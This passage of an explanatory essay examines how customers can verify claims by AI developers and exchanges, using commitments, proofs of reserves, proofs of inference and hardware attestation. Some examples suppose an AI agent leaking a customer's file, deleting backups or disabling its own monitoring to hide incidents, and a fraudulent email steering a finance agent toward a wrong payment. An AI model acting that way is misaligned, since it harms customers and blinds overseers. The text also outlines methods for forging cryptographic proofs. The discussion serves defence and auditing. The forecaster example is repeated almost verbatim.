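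Solatorio (2025) makes a narrower and more convincing claim in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*. In this World Bank design, a separate program compares each figure a chatbot displays with an entry in a source dataset, and marks it "verified" only if the two match under a stated rule. The World Bank put the Philippines' 2024 growth at 5.7%, so an answer of 6% would fail a rule requiring an exact match but could pass one allowing rounding to whole numbers. The data provider can also sign its entries or commit to them with a Merkle tree. Solatorio says that the mark doesn't mean the dataset is true, and warns that users may read too much into it.

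### How far confidence should move

The customer still has to decide how much more to believe the developer because of its record. Bayes' rule gives the answer in a simple form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds are the odds someone would give the claim before seeing the record, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterwards. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the record is if the claim is true than if it is false. The sceptic argues that a dishonest developer can produce the record as easily as an honest one, which would make the ratio 1 and leave the odds unchanged.

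If 100 developers all claim to have had no incidents and 60 of them are telling the truth, the customer starts with a 60% probability that any one developer's claim is true, or odds of 1.5 (60 to 40). The table compares three kinds of evidence, using invented figures.

| Evidence | True claims that have it | False claims that have it | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
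| A signature that anyone can add to any claim | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 1 | 60% |
| A binding record that deters half of the false claimants | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 2 | 75% |
| A pass from an auditor who passes 95% of true claims and 20% of false ones | 57 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 4.75 | about 88% |

In the second row, the odds rise from 1.5 to 3, or a probability of 75%. In the third, they rise to 7.125, or about 88%.

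The first row assumes the customer already knows that the developer made the claim. If she suspected an impostor, the signature would be very useful. The signature may also make it easier to sue the developer later. If so, some false claimants will hesitate to sign, which makes the case more like the second row.

### Deterrence

The second row is the best answer to the sceptic. The customer's confidence rises from 60% to 75% before anyone outside has checked anything, because 20 of the dishonest developers chose not to leave a record they couldn't change later.

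*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that works on this principle. An AI system returns an answer, such as a tax calculation, with a proof that the answer follows from the inputs under published rules. The organisation that wants to use the answer has an independent program check the proof. Before acting, it commits the question, rules, answer and proof, with a timestamp, to a ledger that nobody can rewrite, so it can't later claim to have relied on a different answer. It reveals the proof only if there is an audit. The paper leaves out of scope whether the inputs are authentic and whether the rules are the right ones.

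But a record like this deters nobody unless someone might audit it. Suppose a developer caught making a false claim loses 200 in fines and lost contracts, and the gains from a false claim are spread evenly from 0 to 200 across the 40 dishonest developers. Each makes the false claim only if the gain exceeds the expected loss.

- If the chance of exposure is 50%, the expected loss is 100. Half of the 40 drop out, and the customer's confidence is 60 out of 80, or 75%.
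- If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is 20. Only 4 drop out, and her confidence is 60 out of 96, or 62.5%.
- If nobody will ever look, all 40 go ahead and she is back at 60%.

The chance that a false claim is exposed is the chance that someone checks it, multiplied by the chance that a check would show it is false. Cryptography can increase the second chance. A developer that can rewrite its log after learning of an audit is unlikely to be caught, and a binding record prevents this. But if nobody checks, the claim won't be exposed however good the cryptography is. The checker also needs something else to compare the record with, since a log that was false from the start will match its own hashes.

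The reliability thesis, that no mechanism makes an unchecked statement reliable, is too strong as it stands. An unchecked claim can deserve more confidence if the claimant has good reason to expect that someone will check it. The checker doesn't have to be an authority, since a journalist or another customer with access to the evidence might be enough.

The 75% also assumes that every honest developer publishes a record. Some may not, because of the cost or their lawyers' advice. If only 48 of the 60 do, the customer's confidence in a developer with a record falls to 48 out of 68, or about 71%.

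She could combine the record with an audit. If the auditor passes 57 of the 60 honest developers and 4 of the 20 remaining dishonest ones, her confidence that a developer who passes is honest reaches 57 out of 61, or about 93%. However, the dishonest developers who weren't deterred may be good at fooling auditors, in which case 93% is too high.

### Opening only the winner

A claimant can also mislead people without breaking any commitment. Suppose a forecaster who wants to look brilliant picks ten yes/no questions about the coming year, which have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers. In January he writes out every set, appends a random number to each, and publishes the 1,024 hashes in places where nobody will notice how many there are. In December he opens only the commitment to the one correct set.

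Suppose that in January a forecaster publishes a separate hash for each of the 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and later reveals only the set that proved correct. Anyone can confirm that its hash was public in January and that he hasn't changed an answer. The result looks impressive because, if the questions were as hard to call as coin tosses, someone who guessed once would have had one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right. But it is no evidence of skill, because he was certain to have a perfect set to reveal whether or not he knew anything.

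He could even do it with one published value, by putting all 1,024 sets into a Merkle tree and posting the root. To open the winning set, he would have to supply the ten hashes that connect it to the root. A careful reader would catch him, because a tree with ten-hash paths has room for 1,024 entries.

The developer could do the same with its definition of "safety incident" by committing to twenty definitions before the month begins and later opening the one most favorable to it. The customer can prevent this by asking for exactly one commitment, sent to her before the month starts, and treating a refusal to open it as a failure.

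### The debts an exchange leaves out

Cryptocurrency exchanges have more experience with this problem than AI developers do. An exchange holds coins for its customers, who want to know that it could pay them all back. Many exchanges now publish a "proof of reserves", and the fuller versions compare the coins the exchange controls with the total it owes. An exchange in financial trouble has an incentive to understate that total.

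*Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) describes the main designs for such proofs. An early design uses a Merkle tree in which each leaf holds a customer's balance and each higher node holds the sum of the two below it, so the root contains the total debt. Each customer can ask for the path from her own balance to the root. That path reveals something about other customers' balances, so a later design publishes a list of Pedersen commitments instead.

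Pedersen commitments have the convenient property that multiplying two of them gives a commitment to the sum. Suppose an exchange owes one customer 3 and another 4, and uses the small numbers from before. With *r* = 5 the first commitment is 6, and with *r* = 2 the second is 13. Their product is 78, which leaves 9. The exchange opens this as a total of 7 with *r* = 5 + 2 = 7, and anyone can confirm that 4⁷ × 9⁷ also leaves 9. The individual balances stay secret. (The exchange could still invent a customer with a balance of −3 to lower the total, so it also has to prove that no committed balance is negative.)

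None of this helps if the exchange leaves a customer off the list, because the sum will be correct for the customers who remain. Only the missing customer can notice, and only if she looks. If a share *c* of customers check and the exchange omits *k* of them, the chance that at least one notices is

1 − (1 − *c*)ᵏ,

provided that customers decide independently whether to check. With 5% checking and 40 omitted, the chance that nobody notices is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that someone does is about 87%.

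That would deter most exchanges, but 5% is optimistic. Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026), in *LPOR*, assume that only 0.01% to 0.1% of customers check an ordinary Merkle proof, because checking requires running cryptographic software. At those rates the 87% falls to between 0.4% and 4%. Their design publishes an anonymous list of balances, split into standard amounts, that customers can search and add up without special software. They hope this would raise participation to between 0.5% and 5%. All of these rates are assumptions.

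The exchange also chooses whom to omit. If it picks 40 people who haven't logged in for years, the relevant rate of checking is theirs, not the average customer's. Mohamed and Karame describe a worse possibility, in which the exchange makes a deal with a large customer. She agrees not to check while it records her balance as zero, and in return she can withdraw her money before anyone else. She takes no risk, because she can still check later and complain that the exchange cheated her. If all 40 omitted customers have such a deal and keep to it, the chance that anyone notices is zero.

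Their remedy requires a customer's signature for every change to her balance, in a form that auditors can check without seeing the balances. Alice could appear with a zero balance only by signing away her money, so she could no longer claim to be a victim. This replaces customers' regular checks with checks by auditors, whom the scheme assumes to be honest.

### What the official warnings add

Exchanges can also mislead customers about their assets. *Assessing the Solvency of Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2023) explains that, besides listing its wallet addresses, an exchange must show that it controls the keys and how much it owes. Even then, two exchanges could lend each other coins for the day of the proof.

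The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. Its *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023) warns investors that proof-of-reserve reports are not audits and "do not provide any meaningful assurance". The warning gives the views of PCAOB's investor-protection staff and is not a rule. The procedures behind these reports probably don't cover what the exchange owes or whether it borrowed the assets. In some engagements, the exchange's management decides which procedures the outside firm carries out, and it can also decide whether to publish the result. A committed list of debts answers part of this criticism, but not the parts about borrowing and management's choices.

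In *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work* (July 2023), the chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told accounting firms that it is false to suggest such work is on a par with an audit. The chief accountant also said that a firm whose client makes misleading statements about the work should consider a "noisy withdrawal", which means publicly dissociating itself from the client.

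Choosing when to publish is another form of selective revealing. Protos' *Crypto.com hasn't published a proof of reserves in four years* (2026) reports that the exchange's only platform-wide proof dates from December 2022. The accounting firm behind it suspended all its crypto work a week later. The gap doesn't show that Crypto.com is short of money, but a regular schedule would make a missing report easier to notice. OKX, a competitor, had published 45 monthly reports in a row by July 2026.

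Even an accurate proof covers only a moment. Binance's last proof before the theft showed assets of $171 billion and was dated 28 October, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Binance gradually reopens withdrawals after the hack* (2026). The Block's *Binance* (2026) dates the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange to 29 October. Binance says it covered the loss from its own funds, and its next proof, two days later, again showed enough bitcoin to cover what it owed. But customers had been unable to withdraw their money for more than two days, according to The Straits Times' *Binance clients pull US$4.7 billion after hack as crypto world studies fallout* (2026).

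### Who would notice a missing incident?

When an exchange leaves out a debt, the customer it owes knows her balance and wants her money. Often nobody is in that position when an AI developer leaves an incident out of its log. Suppose the developer's agent emailed a customer's file to a stranger on 12 September, and the developer didn't log it. The customer may never find out, and the stranger may delete the email. The mail provider has a record of the delivery but no reason to think anything was wrong with it.

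Hidden incidents are also less likely to be detected than hidden debts, because an exchange has to hide many debts, or a few very large ones, to make a difference to its total, while one hidden incident is enough to make "no incidents" false. With *k* = 1, the chance that someone notices is *c*. If the affected customer has a 5% chance of finding out and checking, the developer has a 95% chance of going undetected.

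Receipts could improve these odds. Every outside system the agent deals with, such as a mail provider or a bank, could require a signed receipt for each action and check every night that the developer's committed log contains it. Because these checks would be automated, *c* could be close to 100% for actions that involve these systems. Zhao's idea is to compare the developer's log with an independent gateway, and receipts would extend that comparison to everyone the agent deals with.

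Some incidents would still be missed. If the agent deletes the developer's backups or turns off its own monitoring, no outside system has a receipt. The log could also record the leak of 12 September as "email sent", which matches the receipt but doesn't identify the leak as an incident. Someone would have to check the entries against the definition of an incident to find it. The developer can also pay an affected customer to keep quiet, which puts her in Alice's position.

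A customer who discovers that her leak is missing from the log needs someone to complain to. Mohamed and Karame point out that proofs of liabilities assume a "Judge" who will act when customers report a problem, and incident logs need one too. If she has a signed receipt for the email, the judge can compare it with the log, but otherwise the judge has only her account and the developer's to go on.

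## What a proof of computation establishes

A commitment fixes what the developer recorded, but the developer also makes claims about what it computed, such as that a classifier flagged nothing in the log. If the customer can't rerun a computation because the inputs are private or the job is too big for her laptop, she needs another way to check it that doesn't require trusting an expert who has rerun it.

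Such methods exist, and they work even when the developer has far more computing power than she does. The easiest method to follow checks the multiplication of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in running a language model.

### Freivalds' test

Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The developer claims that their product is the matrix *C* with the rows (4, 4) and (10, 9), although the last entry should be 8. The customer could find the mistake by doing the multiplication, but for two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns the textbook method needs about 69 billion multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published a much cheaper test in the 1970s:

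1. The customer tosses a coin for each column of *C* and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Say she gets the vector (1, 1).
2. She multiplies *B* by the vector. For each row, she multiplies the entries by the matching entries of the vector and adds up the results, which gives (2, 3). She then multiplies *A* by (2, 3) in the same way and gets (8, 18).
3. She multiplies *C* by her original vector and gets (8, 19).
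4. The two results differ, so *C* is not the product of *A* and *B*.

A correct product always passes, but this false one fails for (0, 1) and (1, 1). It passes for (0, 0) and (1, 0) because they multiply the wrong entry by zero, so one round catches it half the time.

For larger matrices, one round catches a false product at least half the time, because the possible vectors can be sorted into pairs that differ only in the coordinate that multiplies one particular wrong entry. Switching from one vector of a pair to the other changes the gap between the two results by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero for both, and at least one of them exposes the error.

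With 20 independent rounds, a false product has at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of passing, or about one in a million. For the large matrices, those 20 rounds take about a billion multiplications, less than 2% of the work of finding the product. Cryptographers call a check sound if a false statement passes it only with negligible probability. A customer who wants a smaller chance of error can run ten more rounds, which reduces it to at most about one in a billion.

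This assumes that the developer doesn't know the vector when it chooses *C*. If it knows that she will use (1, 1), it can claim that the second row is (11, 7), and the test will pass because 11 + 7 = 10 + 8. If the matrices have more than 20 columns, the developer can find a false product that passes for 20 known vectors.

The customer can check the proof without an authority, expertise or much computing power. She still needs one part of an outside verifier, a random coin toss that the developer must not control or predict.

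She also can't pass her confidence on to anyone else. If she shows a colleague the vectors and the results, he has to trust that she didn't tell the developer the vectors in advance. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes on his blog, A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, that a dishonest verifier could help a prover cheat by leaking the challenges (here, the vectors).

### Replacing the coin with a hash

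The Fiat–Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir devised in 1986, turns a live exchange into a file that anyone can check. In our example, the developer would hash *A*, *B* and *C* together and derive the 20 vectors from the result. Anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the developer used the right vectors. If the developer changes *C* to suit the vectors, the hash changes and so do the vectors.

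However, the developer can now test false products in private. It can make up a million, hash each one and keep any that passes, so an error of one in a million is far too high. Published systems aim for a much lower error. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a program for proving runs of language models and calculates an error of about 2⁻¹⁰³. At a billion billion attempts per second, a cheater would need roughly 300,000 years to find a false product that passes.

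The hash must also cover *C*, because if the developer hashed only *A* and *B*, it would know the vectors before choosing *C* and could cheat as before. *zkComposer* (2026), a paper on speeding up proofs for AI models, gives the general rule that each challenge must come from a hash of every message the prover has sent so far.

Programmers often break this rule. *Unfaithful Claims* (2026), by the security firm OtterSec, describes six proof systems that left some of the claimed values out of the hash. An attacker could have used them to "prove" that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. All six teams have since fixed the problem, usually by changing a line or two. Their tests had missed it because they ran an honest prover, whose proofs passed. One of the six systems belongs to Polyhedra, whose chief technology officer wrote the opinion piece that promised "trustless" verification of AI models.

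### False proofs that work with any hash function

Those six failures were programming mistakes. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) describe a problem that remains even when the programmers make no mistakes.

Security proofs for the Fiat–Shamir transform usually treat the hash function as perfectly random, which no program could be, even though real hash functions are short programs. Cryptographers had known for two decades that this difference can make a protocol insecure, but the only known examples were protocols designed to fail. The 2025 attack works on a standard protocol that companies already use.

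The protocol builds on GKR, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, and checks a computation layer by layer, starting from the output. Suppose a program outputs 7 and 6, but its developer claims that it outputs 0 and 0. The verifier treats each pair as the heights of a straight line at *X* = 0 and *X* = 1, so the true line is 7 − *X* and the claimed line is zero everywhere. She picks a point at random (from about 2¹²⁴ values in Solberg's system). Two different lines cross at most once, so they almost certainly differ at that point. She can't see the true line, so the protocol turns the claim about its height at that point into a claim about the layer before, and so on back to the input.

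If the random point were 7, where the lines cross, the developer would only have to prove that the true line has height zero there, which is correct, so every later check would pass. This hardly ever happens when a coin picks the point. With Fiat–Shamir, the point is a hash of the program's fingerprint, the claimed output and a commitment to the private input, and a program can compute that hash. Khovratovich and colleagues construct a program that computes its own challenge point and then outputs two numbers whose line crosses zero exactly there. A program can't easily contain its own fingerprint, so the cheater supplies it as the private input. The two outputs always differ by one, so they can't both be zero, but the proof that they are both zero passes every time.

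The paper's two main theorems are these:

- *Basic attack.* For any hash function and any commitment scheme of the kind the protocol needs, a cheater can construct a program and an accepted proof of a false statement about its output. The condition is that the protocol allows programs deep enough to compute both the hash and the commitment, where depth is the number of steps that have to happen one after another.
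- *Extended attack.* Given a program, an input and any desired output, a cheater can rewrite the program so that it still computes exactly the same function, and produce an accepted proof that it gives the desired output. The private input must have room for the program's fingerprint, and the protocol must allow the extra depth of the rewritten program.

In both cases the cheater picks the program after the hash function is fixed. The extended attack is more worrying for a customer because testing can't reveal it. The rewritten program gives the right answer on every input, and the flaw lies in how it computes that answer. To rule out the flaw, she would have to read the code or build the program herself from a description she trusts.

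Khovratovich and colleagues suggest keeping the programs too shallow to compute the hash, either by using a deeper hash function or by making the prover commit to some intermediate values. They say it is an open question whether this is enough. They warned Polyhedra, which added protections along these lines. They also think very simple, standardized programs are probably safe, but fixing the program in advance isn't always enough, because some fixed programs are general enough to run others.

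Experts disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025), a post on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but doesn't expect it to lead to practical attacks, because the situations are "still highly contrived". Green is more worried. Many systems shrink a long proof by proving that it has been checked, and the checking program has to contain the hash function, so programs that compute the hash are not unusual. Solberg plans to shrink Sable's large proofs this way. That doesn't make Sable vulnerable, because it commits to its intermediate values.

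A follow-up paper, *How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026), shows that the attack also works on systems that generate the formal statement by running a program, if the attacker controls the program. These include variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora. The paper also gives a better remedy, which is to derive the first challenge from a hash of the generated statement instead of a hash of the program. Fenzi proves that the security of these systems then reduces to that of the same protocol applied directly to the formal statement.

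Schneier's forecast has held up so far, in that none of this work reports a theft or a forged proof in use. Still, someone who receives a proof should ask who wrote the program it refers to. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves that GKR is sound for one application but does not analyze Fiat–Shamir. A customer with a lot at stake can avoid the difficulties with Fiat–Shamir by asking for an interactive proof and choosing the random challenges herself.

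### What a proof of AI inference covers

Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference, and a proof of inference establishes a statement of the form

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*).

Here *y* is the model's output, *x* is the prompt, and *W* is the weights, which the provider has fixed with a public commitment. Language models choose words partly at random, and *r* is the seed that determines those random choices. *F* is the exact procedure that computes *y* from *W*, *x* and *r*.

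For matrix products, most systems use the sumcheck protocol, which is related to Freivalds' test and halves the number of terms in a long sum after each random challenge. For functions that are awkward to write as sums and products, systems use a table of permitted input-output pairs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table.

If the proof passes, the customer knows that the provider didn't substitute a smaller, cheaper model for the one it committed to. Providers have a real incentive to do this, and without a proof the customer would be unlikely to notice. What else the proof rules out depends on the details of *F*. Solberg's proofs cover every word of a reply, the rule for stopping, and random choices that depend on a number supplied by the customer. Solberg says that FlashProve, a competing system from Anthropic, doesn't check the random choices and accepts a reply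 that the provider has cut short as if it were complete.

Many things that a customer might care about are not in the formula:

- *Which model it is.* The commitment identifies a set of weights, not a name or a reputation. If the weights are public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from them. Otherwise the customer has to take someone's word that these are the weights an auditor tested.
- *Whether the prompt was true.* If a finance agent reads the fraudulent email about the account ending in 4417, the email is part of *x*. The proof will then show that the model correctly processed a lie.
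- *Whether the answer is right.* A model that makes a mistake has a valid proof of having made it.
- *What happened elsewhere.* The proof covers neither the runs that the provider didn't show nor what an agent did with the output.

The model in the proof also differs numerically from the model that people know. Ordinary inference uses rounded decimals, and its results can vary slightly between machines. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so Solberg converts the model to whole numbers. On a standard collection of text, the converted version of a 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions. The loss looks smaller for two other models he tested on exam questions and school mathematics, whose converted versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A benchmark result for the original model therefore doesn't automatically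 apply to the version in the proof.

### What proving costs

Proofs of inference require much less computation than they used to, but still far more than the inference itself. The table gives figures from papers published in 2026. The papers use different machines, model sizes and security guarantees, so only large differences between the figures mean much.

| System | Model | Length of run | Hardware | Proving time per token |
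|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | 16 tokens | 32 processor threads | 6.5 seconds |
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | One graphics processor | 0.39 seconds |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | One graphics processor | 0.023 seconds |
| FlashProve | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | One graphics processor | 0.009 seconds |

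The DeepProve figure comes from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026). That paper also found that going from 4 to 32 tokens multiplied the total time by only about 1.8, so very short runs take more time per token than long ones. The zkLLM figure comes from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026). Solberg reports the other two, including the one for his competitor. The survey also lists a vendor's claim of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model, taken from a blog post that has not been peer-reviewed. The overhead is worse for training, where proving one step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as running it.

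Proving a run with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as the run itself. Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, at public prices for graphics processors. The proof is about 135 megabytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to leak a secret model's weights, so he recommends Sable for auditors and for models whose weights are public. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 megabytes.

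Checking can take far less work than this. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's computation piece by piece. For one common type of component, it takes 5 to 6 seconds to produce a proof of about 2,000 bytes, which anyone can check in 22 milliseconds. Its weak point is memory, since even a medium-sized example of another component, attention, needed more than 128 gigabytes.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a much faster method with a weaker guarantee. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a run and opens only a few of them. The commitment takes about 6 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove a run of the same 7-billion-parameter model. But a cheater's chance of success depends on how easily different models' intermediate values can be distinguished, rather than on a problem that cryptographers believe to be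 hard.

Customers could also save money by asking for proofs of only some answers. Suppose a provider commits to all its answers for the month, and the customer then picks 100 at random and asks for proofs. If the provider used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, the chance that she picks none of those is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At Solberg's price, the 100 proofs would cost $6.40. This works for the same reason as Freivalds' test, and fails in the same way if the provider can guess which answers she will pick.

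### Certified at 99%, accurate below 30%

The proofs so far have concerned single answers, but a customer usually wants to know something more general, such as how often the model is right. A provider can prove this too, in a sense. It commits to the model, runs it on audit questions with known answers, and proves in zero knowledge that the model scored above 99%. The auditor learns this without seeing the model.

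Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* how little such a certificate may be worth. They obtained one for a model that scored over 99% on the audit data but under 30% on fresh examples from the same source. Nobody forged anything and the cryptography worked as designed, but the certificate covered only the audit data, while the customer needed to know how the model would behave on other data.

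Many existing schemes guarantee only that the committed model behaved in a certain way on a fixed set of examples, which guarantees nothing about other examples of the same kind. Luck and colleagues propose a stronger definition that requires a certified property to carry over to fresh data from the same distribution. They give a general template for audits and prove that it meets this definition.

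Suppose the provider has to commit to its model before the auditor draws 100 new examples at random. A model that is right 30% of the time would get at least 99 right with a probability of about 1 in 10⁵⁰, however it was trained. A model that is right 95% of the time would do so in about 4% of audits, so 100 examples are enough to expose a useless model but too few to tell a good one from a very good one. The examples serve the same purpose as the customer's coin tosses, and they have to come from someone the provider doesn't control.

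The audit's guarantee covers only data like the auditor's and only the model that the provider committed to. A provider could get a certificate for one model and serve another. Proofs of inference could prevent that by tying each answer to the weights that passed the audit.

### Bugs inside verified code

The certificates in the last example failed because the formal statement was narrower than the claim people took from it. This is the specification gap we saw with Lean's subtraction rule, and it also affects the cryptographic software that all these proofs and signatures depend on.

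Some of this software comes with a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification, a mathematical description of what it should do. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) examines two such libraries, Cryspen's libcrux and hpke-rs, and describes thirteen vulnerabilities that the proofs did not prevent.

Nine of the thirteen bugs were in parts of the code that nobody had claimed to verify. One of these caused decryption failures in a component of the messaging app Signal. Such bugs matter to a user who has heard that the library is "formally verified" and assumes that all of it is, although they don't discredit the proofs.

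The other four were in the specifications and proofs. Three concerned ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. One specification had a wrong constant, another left out a step of the calculation, and one proof was of a false statement. The fourth was a wrong description of multiplication in a related standard for signatures, and other proofs relied on that description. If the specification has the wrong constant, a proof that the code matches it can't show that the code follows the standard.

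Cryspen co-founder Karthikeyan Bhargavan (2026) agrees in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that verified libraries can have bugs, and says that the guarantees cover only the verified modules. Users also have to trust the compiler, the proof checker and the translation tools. He writes that in an older project of about 245,000 lines of verified code, his team twice found mistakes in the specifications and had to change the code and the proofs. About libcrux, he writes that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

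Bhargavan's post appeared on 12 February, a week after Kobeissi's first version. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, replied with *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), whose title directly contradicts Bhargavan. ("CE Labs" is Kobeissi's name for Cryspen.) The count of thirteen comes from a later rewrite of the paper, so Bhargavan's post can't be an answer to all four. According to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that openly takes Kobeissi's side, Cryspen later published its own security warnings with the severity ratings Kobeissi had proposed.

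The two men disagree less about principle than the titles suggest. Both accept that a proof is only as good as its specification and that users need to know which parts are verified. Kobeissi compares Cryspen's libraries with Amazon's and finds the same types of failure in both, but he also finds that the companies differ greatly in how clearly they tell users what the proofs cover. His follow-up, *Verification Facade* (2026), adds that the tool that translates Cryspen's code for the proof checker can lose or distort properties that matter for security.

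Despite these limits, verified code has an advantage over unverified code because the proofs rule out whole classes of common mistakes, and reviewers can spend their time on what remains. Someone still has to read the specification, and it should not be the person who wrote it.

### Agents that attach proofs to their actions

If a formal statement can describe a piece of software, it might also describe what an AI agent is allowed to do. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that agents attach to each important action a proof that the action complies with an agreed policy. The system that receives the action, such as a bank, checks the proof first and refuses the action if the check fails.

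To make this possible, Gabbay translates logic into arithmetic. A condition becomes a formula that gives 0 if the condition holds and a positive number if it doesn't:

- "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)², which is 0 only if the two are equal.
- "This and that" becomes a sum, since two numbers that are never negative add up to 0 only if both are 0.
- "This or that" becomes a product, which is 0 if either factor is.

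Take a policy which requires that the finance agent pay exactly the amount on the invoice, and only to an account ending in 5208 or 6630. If the invoice is for 900, the agent pays *a*, and *s* is the end of the account number, then the formula is

(*a* − 900)² + (*s* − 5208)²(*s* − 6630)².

A payment of 900 to account 5208 gives 0. A payment of 950 to the same account gives 50² = 2,500, so the agent can't produce a valid proof and the bank refuses to pay. If the fraudster's email gets the agent to try to send 900 to account 4417, the result is a large positive number, and that payment fails too.

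This improves on a signed log, which would only have recorded the loss. It can enforce a promise, like the mail gateway that blocks unapproved emails. It also works however the agent was built, because the bank doesn't need to know anything about the underlying model. But if an employee had already been fooled into adding 4417 to the approved accounts, the formula would give 0 and the proof would still be valid.

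Gabbay likewise says that a certificate under his own proposal doesn't show that the policy was wise, that the software translating it into formulas is free of bugs, or that the system's parameters were chosen properly. He writes that the specification gap "cannot be closed by mathematics, logic or cryptography alone". His paper works out the mathematics and sketches the certificate, but it reports no working system or measurements of how much computation it would need.

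The bank may not need a proof for a policy this simple. If it has the invoice and the list of accounts, it can evaluate the formula itself in a fraction of a second. Proofs are worthwhile when the calculation is long or the company doesn't want to show the bank some of the data, such as the company's budget or its contracts with other suppliers.

When data is private, the bank checks only that some data exists which satisfies the policy. If the invoice is private, an agent that wants to pay out 900 can make up an invoice for 900, and the statement "there is an invoice for this amount" will be true. The policy therefore has to require more, such as the supplier's signature on the invoice. The proof can confirm that the signature matches a certain public key without showing the invoice to the bank. The bank or the company must already know that the key belongs to the supplier, because the proof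 can't confirm that.

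## Where the first trust comes from

A bank that checks the signature on a supplier's invoice may have learned the supplier's public key from a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to that company. To check the certificate, the bank needs the public key of whoever signed it, and that key also has to come from somewhere. The chain ends at a key, device or organisation that the bank accepts without a further check. Security engineers call this the trust root. Every scheme described so far has at least one, even if it is only the customer's own laptop.

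### Tracing a scheme to its root

A customer can find the roots of a scheme by asking the same questions about each check in it:

1. What does the check compare the evidence with? Usually it is a key, a parameter, a device's report or a published file.
2. Who supplied that item, and how did it reach her?
3. Can she check that party's work? If so, she repeats the questions for the new check. If not, she has found a root.
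4. What false statement would pass if that party were dishonest, careless or hacked?
5. Does the claimant control that party?

The customer checks the signature on the developer's record using the developer's public key, which she downloaded from the developer's website. She is therefore relying on the website and on the certificate authority that vouched for its identity. Someone who broke into the site and replaced both the record and the key could make a forgery pass.

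In *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, Vinjam and Narukulla (2025) propose that companies run AI models on their own machines and attach a certificate to each answer. A security chip called a TPM (trusted platform module) signs a record containing the time, the software version, and hashes of the prompt, the answer and the manifest that identifies the model's weights. They say any third party can verify a certificate in five steps.

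| Step | What the verifier compares | Who she relies on | What could go wrong there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chip's certificate with the manufacturer's root certificate | The chip maker | The maker certifies a key that isn't in a genuine chip |
| 2 | The signature on the record with the chip's attestation key | Whoever confirmed that this key is in that chip | An ordinary program's signature passes as the chip's |
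| 3 | The chip's measurements of the machine's software with a list of approved values | The publisher of the system image, and whoever wrote the list | Approved software writes false records |
| 4 | The hash of the model's manifest with the manifest the vendor published | The model vendor | The vendor publishes a manifest for a different model from the one it advertises |
| 5 | The hash of the answer with the hash in the record | Nobody new, since she computes the hash herself | Someone finds a way to break the hash function |

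The party in step 2 is easy to overlook. A TPM's certificate covers one key, but the chip signs records with another, so step 1 doesn't show that the signing key is in the chip. A certificate authority can vouch for the connection between the keys. Alternatively, the verifier can send the chip an encrypted challenge that it will answer only if it holds both keys. The challenge removes the need for that authority but works only on a running machine, so a court that reads the certificate two years later has to trust whoever ran the challenge.

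Step 3 matters because the chip does not monitor the model as it runs. A program on the machine assembles the record, and the chip signs whatever it receives. The claim that this model gave this answer therefore depends on the program. The chip only helps to establish which program the machine loaded, so somebody still has to read that program. The measurements may also stay the same if a hacker takes over the program after it starts. And if the developer both publishes the system image and writes the list of approved values, step 3 depends on trusting the claimant.

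Attestation also assumes that a machine's owner can't extract the secrets held in its hardware. In 2025 researchers broke the isolation that attestation depends on by attaching cheap devices to servers' memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand attacks by people with physical access to the machine. A developer that runs its agent on its own servers has that access, so the customer might prefer an agent that runs in somebody else's data centre.

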